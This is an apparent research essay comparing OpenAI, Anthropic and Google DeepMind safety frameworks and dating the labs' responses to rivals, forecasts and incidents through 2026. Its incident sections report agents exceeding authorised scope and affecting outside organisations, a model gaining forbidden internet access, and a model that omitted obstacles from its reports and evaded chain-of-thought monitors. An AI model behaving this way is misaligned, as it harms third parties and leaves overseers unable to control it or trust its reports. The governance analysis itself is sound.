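| OpenAI | As useful as a mid-career engineer for every researcher | Superhuman research agent, or five times the 2024 pace for months | Stronger security at the first level; at the second, no further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
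| Google DeepMind | Progress well above historical rates | Could replace any AI research team | Stronger protection against theft; a reviewed safety case before large-scale internal use |

OpenAI has the strictest consequence in the table, but one of its two tests for "Critical" would be met very late. That test requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for "several months". If OpenAI took that to mean three months, it would make 15 months' worth of 2024 progress before the test was met. The other test, a superhuman research agent, could be met earlier, but a lab with such an agent has already automated much of its research.

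Each company decides for itself whether a model has crossed the line. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on each risk report, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. At Google, internal councils review the response.

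### How early the tests would go off

A threshold gives more warning if the lab tests often and sets the alarm some way below the danger level. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required both. The company had to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or every three months if that came sooner. It also had to set the tests so that a model that passed would still be unlikely to reach the danger level with six times as much effective compute.

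Anthropic's illustrative ninefold growth per year makes it possible to convert these margins into time. A *k*-fold increase takes

12 × ln(*k*) / ln(9) months,

and half as long if progress doubles in speed.

| Increase in effective compute | Where it appeared | Months at the normal pace | Months at double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | OpenAI's testing interval, 2023 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 4× | Anthropic's testing interval, 2023 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
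| 6× | Anthropic's safety margin, 2023; Google DeepMind's testing interval, 2024 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| 729× | Nowhere; the margin needed for three years' warning | 36 | 18 |

Even the most generous of these margins, six times the effective compute, gave less than ten months' warning. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, because it could not confidently predict how capable a larger model would be. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities rose smoothly, but warned that it might need numerical predictions later. A lab that can't predict the effect of six times as much effective compute has little hope of testing for the effect of 729 times as much.

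Anthropic dropped the sixfold requirement that month and extended the three-month limit to six months. It had missed the old deadline by three days and found that frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests. The change may well have made each round of testing more reliable, but it also allowed more time to pass between rounds.

Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risk from automated research or sabotage than any model it has publicly analysed. A report can describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier. Neither OpenAI's 2025 framework nor Google DeepMind's sets a fixed interval. Google DeepMind instead uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag that a model may reach a dangerous level before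 the next round of tests. They are designed to give about one testing interval of warning.

Anthropic could meet its threshold before it observes a doubling, because the word "expect" lets the company count a doubling that it only expects. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet its definition of dramatic acceleration, based on its expectations for future models, not current ones, according to the amended share-listing prospectus quoted in Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). It also warned that the data it uses to judge its pace arrive late, so it might identify a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Three days later METR published its findings, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly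 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### The pause that Anthropic withdrew

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities outran its safety measures. But it said at the time that it could imagine loosening these restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

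Anthropic later widened the exception to cover rivals other than rogue states. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still let the company deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the relevant thresholds or had the required safeguards. But by then Anthropic had reserved the right to lower those safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

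Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the unconditional promise. Anthropic explains that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one lab paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the lab that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

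thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone who took a job there because of the pause commitment, for example, can't easily take back the years of work. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from a research group on AI governance, defends the change on balance, because it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. But GovAI also worries that other labs will use it as an excuse to weaken their own, and notes that the new risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

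GovAI's argument is strongest if Anthropic would have broken the promise anyway once it became hard to keep. Nobody can now find out, because Anthropic withdrew the promise before the situation it feared arose. Either way, an unconditional promise, even a doubtful one, gave rivals some evidence that Anthropic would be careful, which they have to estimate when deciding whether to be careful themselves.

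### What depends on rivals

An appendix to Anthropic's policy still contains two conditional promises to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. With a three-month lead, the delay can last about three months at most. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match those competitors' overall level of risk reduction before going ahead.

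A close race against a rival with weak or unknown safeguards meets neither condition, even though the race models predict the most danger there. Anthropic admits that it often won't know whether a condition applies. Its rivals keep their best models private, as it does, so "clear evidence" will be hard to get.

Anthropic also says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases. Since April 2026, the policy has explicitly said that the company may pause whenever it thinks fit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. These statements allow the company to respond fast but don't commit it to doing so.

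Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer builds or releases a model at the "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind says more loosely that its adoption of its own framework may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar measures.

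OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards above the rival's is the best protection against a race to the bottom in any of these clauses, but it still lets safeguards weaken. If three labs with the same clause started with safeguards worth 10 on some scale and one dropped to 4, each of the other two could drop to 5 without breaking the clause. Labs could also relax their safeguards quickly after a rival's careless release, which is easy to see, but would be slow to strengthen them in response to a rival's careful internal practices, as they should, because those are hard to confirm.

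### No trigger three years out

Among the labs' published promises, only OpenAI's Charter has a trigger set as early as two years before AGI, and it concerns a rival's progress. The commitments in the labs' safety frameworks take effect when a capability has arrived or is about to. Anthropic had also committed to preparing early by defining the tests for the next safety level before it built a model at the current one. It dropped this commitment in March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not fall naturally into levels.

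More recent proposals do not look much further ahead. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic said it and other labs should prepare to slow down together in case AI starts creating the next generation of AI. The labs could start preparing at once, but AI research would already be largely automated by the time they slowed down. Amodei also wants labs to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times) reports that he recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. A waiting period is harder to miss than a threshold because every new frontier model triggers it, but it only spreads out progress that is already under way.

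Goals with dates come closer to early preparation, since the lab starts work without waiting for a test result. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one set in February 2026. By January 2027, the company was to have an internal method that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. It met the goal on 6 October, twelve weeks early. But it had set the goal only about ten months ahead, and it describes such goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

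OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which commits each lab to estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. Labs must explain their assumptions, and can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. They include the estimate in a framework that they send to the EU's AI Office, but they don't have to do anything when the date is less than three years away. A lab could add such a requirement itself, for instance by promising to start building a secure computing site once automated research is less than four years away in its median forecast.

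Such a promise, if made three years ahead, would also have to remain in place through many revisions of the lab's policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. It has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some of the changes strengthened outside review, and frequent revision lets a lab respond to new evidence.

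### Legal duties before release

Some laws now cover models that a lab uses only internally. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, places its strictest requirements on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about half an hour of OpenAI's revenue in late 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than a set amount of computing, so the notice can be due before training ends.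 But most of the Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market, and it exempts earlier research and development, so a model that a lab keeps for its own research may be largely exempt. Neither law specifies a capability at which a lab must stop using a model internally.

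## How long labs took to act, 2022 to 2026

Few of these promises have faced a real test, but the labs changed course several times between 2022 and 2026, and outsiders can date many of the steps. The labs were responding to five kinds of signal: a rival's product, a forecast, a capability threshold, an incident, and signs that AI was speeding up its own development. Companies often announce a decision weeks after making it, so some responses were faster than the public dates suggest.

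### A rival's product

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, which it had shown to the public in May 2021 but not released. Google's managers worried that wrong answers would hurt the company's reputation more than a startup's. Three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red".

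Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release, and opened it to the public on 21 March, 111 days after the release. In its hurry, Google ran an advertisement for Bard that contained a mistake about a space telescope, and its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. On 20 April, 141 days after ChatGPT's release, Google announced that it would merge its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, which it had kept apart since buying DeepMind in 2014. The merged group released its first Gemini model on 6 December 2023, a year and six days after ChatGPT.

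Google had been demonstrating the technology for 18 months before it learned that millions of people wanted to use it. A lab can evidently understand a technology well and still wait for a competitor to act before changing its plans.

Three years later, Google surprised OpenAI by releasing Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and Altman declared his own code red on 1 December. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’*, he paused non-core projects and moved teams to OpenAI's main models. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3. OpenAI must have trained most of it before Gemini 3 appeared, so the 23 days show only how fast a lab can finish and launch a model.

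### A forecast

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI much more capable than people. It gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. OpenAI said it was acting because superintelligence could arrive within the decade. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the work.

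The team lasted 317 days. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI had dissolved the team by 17 May. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* then reported, citing people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and that it had never received the 20% it was promised.

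OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research groups. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* prints the executives' full reply, which promised rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. The executives didn't yet know when their models would meet their safety bar for releases, and said it was fine if this delayed releases.

OpenAI's current target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, 56 months after it announced Superalignment. In a loose sense, the company saw that milestone coming more than three years ahead and assigned people and computing power to it, but it failed to sustain the plan. It had never said how much computing power the team would get in any particular year, so it could fall behind without openly breaking its promise.

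### A capability threshold

On 25 July 2023 Amodei made a narrower forecast, telling a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Anthropic switched on stronger biological safeguards 22 months later, on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards, though it had not shown that it had.

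The labs' specific warnings came much later than Amodei's testimony. On 24 February 2025, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its next model would quite probably need the stronger safeguards. It activated them 87 days later. On 25 February, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It first treated a model as "High" in biology 142 days later, when it launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025.

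In both cases the safeguards took effect when the model went on sale. Anthropic had first described its safeguards in September 2023, so it had 20 months to prepare. Eight days before they took effect, it made the task easier by removing sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its security had to withstand.

This is the best example so far of a lab acting in time. An executive named a dangerous capability about two years ahead, his company wrote down a response, and the response was ready when the company needed it. But it was an easy case, because the danger was specific, the remedy was mostly to add filters and tighten security, and neither company had to stop training any model. In Anthropic's own research, an early version of such a filter added about 24% to the cost of running a model.

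### Incidents in the summer of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal test acted outside their authorised scope and affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face noticed the incident before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI acted quickly once it knew. In an August post, OpenAI says it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold. OpenAI's *Path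 to Astra* says the company restarted the big run on 28 August.

On 7 August, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the July incident, because the model was so capable in cybersecurity. The release began 27 days later, on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity concerns.

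Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had also acted outside their authorised scope, affecting three organisations in tests that dated back to April. It found the cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google disclosed similar cases on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about them. Those cases dated from May, so the public learned of them four months later, though Google may have known earlier.

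Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by the time Anthropic announced these measures on 31 August, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The blog post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes the pause in testing as minor and the pause in training as the important one, though apparently smaller than OpenAI's.

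Anthropic had already been working on prevention. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reports that from early April it had moved many staff, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy. The earliest incident happened that month. Anthropic concedes in *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* that its checks before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

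OpenAI detected its next incident much faster. On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. Stopping the run took about another two and a half hours because an automatic shutdown OpenAI had expected did not happen.

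OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. Before restarting, it used teams of agents to test its defences and fixed the weaknesses they found. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in an earlier review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

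Between July and September, OpenAI cut its recognition delay from about a week to a few minutes. But the first signal may have come before July. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that independent researchers found more incidents, which they say OpenAI knew about and kept quiet.

### The model that OpenAI skipped

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later confirmed that the company had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

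OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the report. Customers got a new top model 17 to 47 days late, depending on which day in October OpenAI had in mind.

The successor's safety record is mixed. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's documentation, which rates the model about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. It is the first model OpenAI has released to the public at the "High" level for self-improvement. It may still be safer than GPT-6.1 Astra would have been, but it isn't clearly safer than the model customers already had.

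### Signs of self-improvement

METR dates the acceleration of Anthropic's research from October 2025. Anthropic first called for an option to slow down, jointly with other labs, in June 2026. Lab employees wrote their letter in July. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI, posted his criticism of both companies. He told NPR he was concerned because he had seen first-hand how fast the systems were improving.

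Four days later, Amodei published his first essay on slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents might do together. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

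His plan has three steps. First, each lab lets outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Amodei also says he did not want a slowdown earlier because models in 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. Studying their alignment then, he argues, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models, so an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

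If he is right, a lab that sees AGI coming three years ahead should not necessarily slow down at once, because it would have little use for the time. This argument is reasonable for experiments on how models behave, but much weaker for secure computing sites, trained staff and new laws, which take years to prepare and don't require the dangerous model to study.

Other companies replied quickly. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO's call to pace AI development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed on the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, while Musk wrote "Dario is right". Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He added that pacing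 did not mean stopping, and that labs did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. On 16 September, OpenAI said that the industry could not responsibly keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

Zvi considers the labs' commitment on evaluators excellent but says they have not fully carried it out. To protect their trade secrets, the labs give evaluators less access than an employee would have.

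Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, defends the strategy behind all this, which he calls a "Race to the Top". The idea is that Anthropic adopts a good practice, recruits and customers reward it, and rivals copy it. Amodei tells new staff who joined because of such a practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Zvi objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even the "top" is woefully inadequate.

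The second essay also proposes a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a rule blocking models above certain thresholds unless safety had kept up. Zvi points out that Amodei, who has promised to stop if AI can't be built safely, doesn't explain how he would know that.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 30 November

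Anthropic took three steps. It moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and alignment. It also barred any newly trained model that advances the frontier from being used in capabilities research for 14 days, though staff can use it for safety work immediately. Finally, it decided to hold back the general release of some newer models until the company gets better at detecting misuse. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, adds that no particular incident prompted the training delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety hasn't improved enough by January.

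A six-week delay matters in this race. At its recent pace, the frontier rises 1.7 points on Epoch's index in that time, nearly as much as Astra's September lead over Anthropic's best model. But Anthropic can keep improving its existing models during the delay, so it will probably lose less than 1.7 points. The delay is small compared with Amodei's own goal, since it would take nearly nine such delays to gain one extra year.

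The 14-day wait is weaker still, at least for now. Suppose a new model makes research *k* times as fast as the previous one did. A lab that waits *w* days before using it loses

*w* × (1 − 1/*k*) days.

If the new model makes research 10% faster, a 14-day wait sets research back about a day, and the 90-day wait at the top of Amodei's proposed range sets it back about eight days. If the model makes research twice as fast, the delays are seven and 45 days. The rule, which Amodei compares to a control rod in a reactor, therefore slows research only a little while AI's contribution is modest, and more as the feedback loop gets stronger.

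In its announcement that day, OpenAI mainly proposed that society limit how far superintelligence can exceed people. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises the proposal, from an essay credited to Altman, Brockman and OpenAI. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve, and a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same.

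To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ, alongside other tests. Perplexity is a way of expressing the loss *L* from the scaling laws:

perplexity = *e*^*L*.

A perplexity of seven means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, perplexity falls from 7.4 to 6.7.

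A lab could therefore forecast years ahead when its models would reach a perplexity threshold, but it could not predict from loss what those models would be able to do by then. Labs also divide text into different units, so their perplexity scores are not directly comparable, and a limit that applied to all of them would need a common test.

OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend largely on whether people can still monitor the models. Thirteen days earlier it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which did better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests. OpenAI reports that the working weeks its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, a larger absolute increase than in any other major research area. The increase came from new hires and transfers, and it sped up after the July incident. The percentage doesn't show how large the safety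 effort was to begin with, or whether it kept up with the growth in what agents do.

### Comparing the response times

The table counts days from the first signal to the first substantial measure.

| Case | Signal | Recognition or decision | Measure in force | Time from signal to measure | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and ChatGPT | 30 Nov 2022 | By 21 Dec 2022 | Bard opened, 21 Mar 2023 | 111 days | Gemini released, 6 Dec 2023 |
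| OpenAI and Gemini 3 | 18 Nov 2025 | 1 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 released, 11 Dec 2025 | 23 days | – |
| Superalignment | A forecast | By 5 July 2023 | Team announced, 5 July 2023 | Unknown | Dissolved after 317 days |
| Anthropic's biological safeguards | 24 Feb 2025 | Same day | 22 May 2025 | 87 days | – |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards | 25 Feb 2025 | Same day | 17 July 2025 | 142 days | – |
| OpenAI's July incident | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | Research pauses, from about 20 July | About 9 days | Last large run restarted, 28 Aug |
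| Anthropic's test incidents | April 2026 | By 30 July 2026 | Training pause, summer 2026 | About 3 months or more | Mostly lifted by 31 Aug |
| OpenAI's September incident | 20 Sept 2026 | Same day | Training pause, 20 Sept | Same day | Lifted 1 Oct |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | By 28 Sept 2026 | Release shelved | Unknown | Successor released, 17 Nov |
| Faster research at Anthropic | Oct 2025 | June 2026; delay decided by 26 Oct | Pre-training delay, Nov 2026 | About 13 months | Due to end in January |

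Labs responded fastest to incidents they noticed themselves, and took months to respond to those they missed. They responded to rivals' products within weeks or a few months, because everyone could see the products and customers could leave. The biological safeguards took longer than some of the emergency pauses, but labs put them in place before the harm they were meant to prevent.

Labs responded most slowly to self-improvement, taking 13 months from the date METR gives for the start of the acceleration. METR worked out that date only in hindsight, and the response took about five months if counted from Anthropic's June post. Self-improvement is also the signal most relevant to AGI, and there was no obvious victim or competitor to force a decision.

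The table leaves out every case where a lab saw a sign and did nothing, because those cases have no response date. This makes labs look more responsive than they were.

Labs can slow down as fast as they speed up, at least for a short time. OpenAI stopped one training run within hours, whereas Google took 20 weeks to announce its merger. The pauses in training ended within weeks, though, while the merger lasted. Hannan and Freeman would probably have expected this, because a short pause doesn't change a company's goals or business model.

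### Costly or convenient?

The pauses after the incidents are ambiguous evidence of caution, because a company interested only in profit might also have made them. A company that can't control its agents risks lawsuits and damage to its own systems, so it has good commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem.

OpenAI nevertheless gave up a lot of work. Its two pauses together stopped reinforcement learning on its most important models for about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. Brockman said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI described the new security standards as bringing "great cost and delays" to its research, and they stayed in force after the pauses ended.

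Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI more than any of its other choices, because customers and competitors could see the gap. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). On an overall index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 has 65 points, GPT-6.2 Astra 62, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60, and the old GPT-6 Astra about 57, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). With no successor to GPT-6 Astra on sale, OpenAI's best public model had fallen behind both rivals' models.

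Critics are harsher about Anthropic's six-week delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the training start. If the chips or the design would not have been ready until January anyway, Anthropic gave up nothing by delaying. The company had described the delay as a risk to investors in its share-listing prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before presenting it to the public as leadership on safety. Meanwhile it kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay.

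The prospectus also supports Anthropic's account, as Tech Trenches acknowledges. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the company probably moved something. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

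Anthropic has a stronger example in Mythos, a model it held back from February to June 2026. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. That is his own estimate, but outsiders can see a delayed launch much more easily than a delayed training run.

Another criticism is that the labs want rules that would protect them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, told the essay's readers that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker. He also complained that Amodei had no plan for holding the regulators accountable. Amodei's demands only partly fit the first complaint, because two of them are unlikely to come from a company that wanted only protection. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he says that following the law should not shield a company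 from being sued.

In February, Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause, yet by November it was delaying alone, though only by weeks. OpenAI has complained that it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow similar standards, which is why neither company is likely to go much further by itself. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Meta's acceleration. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", which Amodei gave as a reason to slow down. Google then released its four models.
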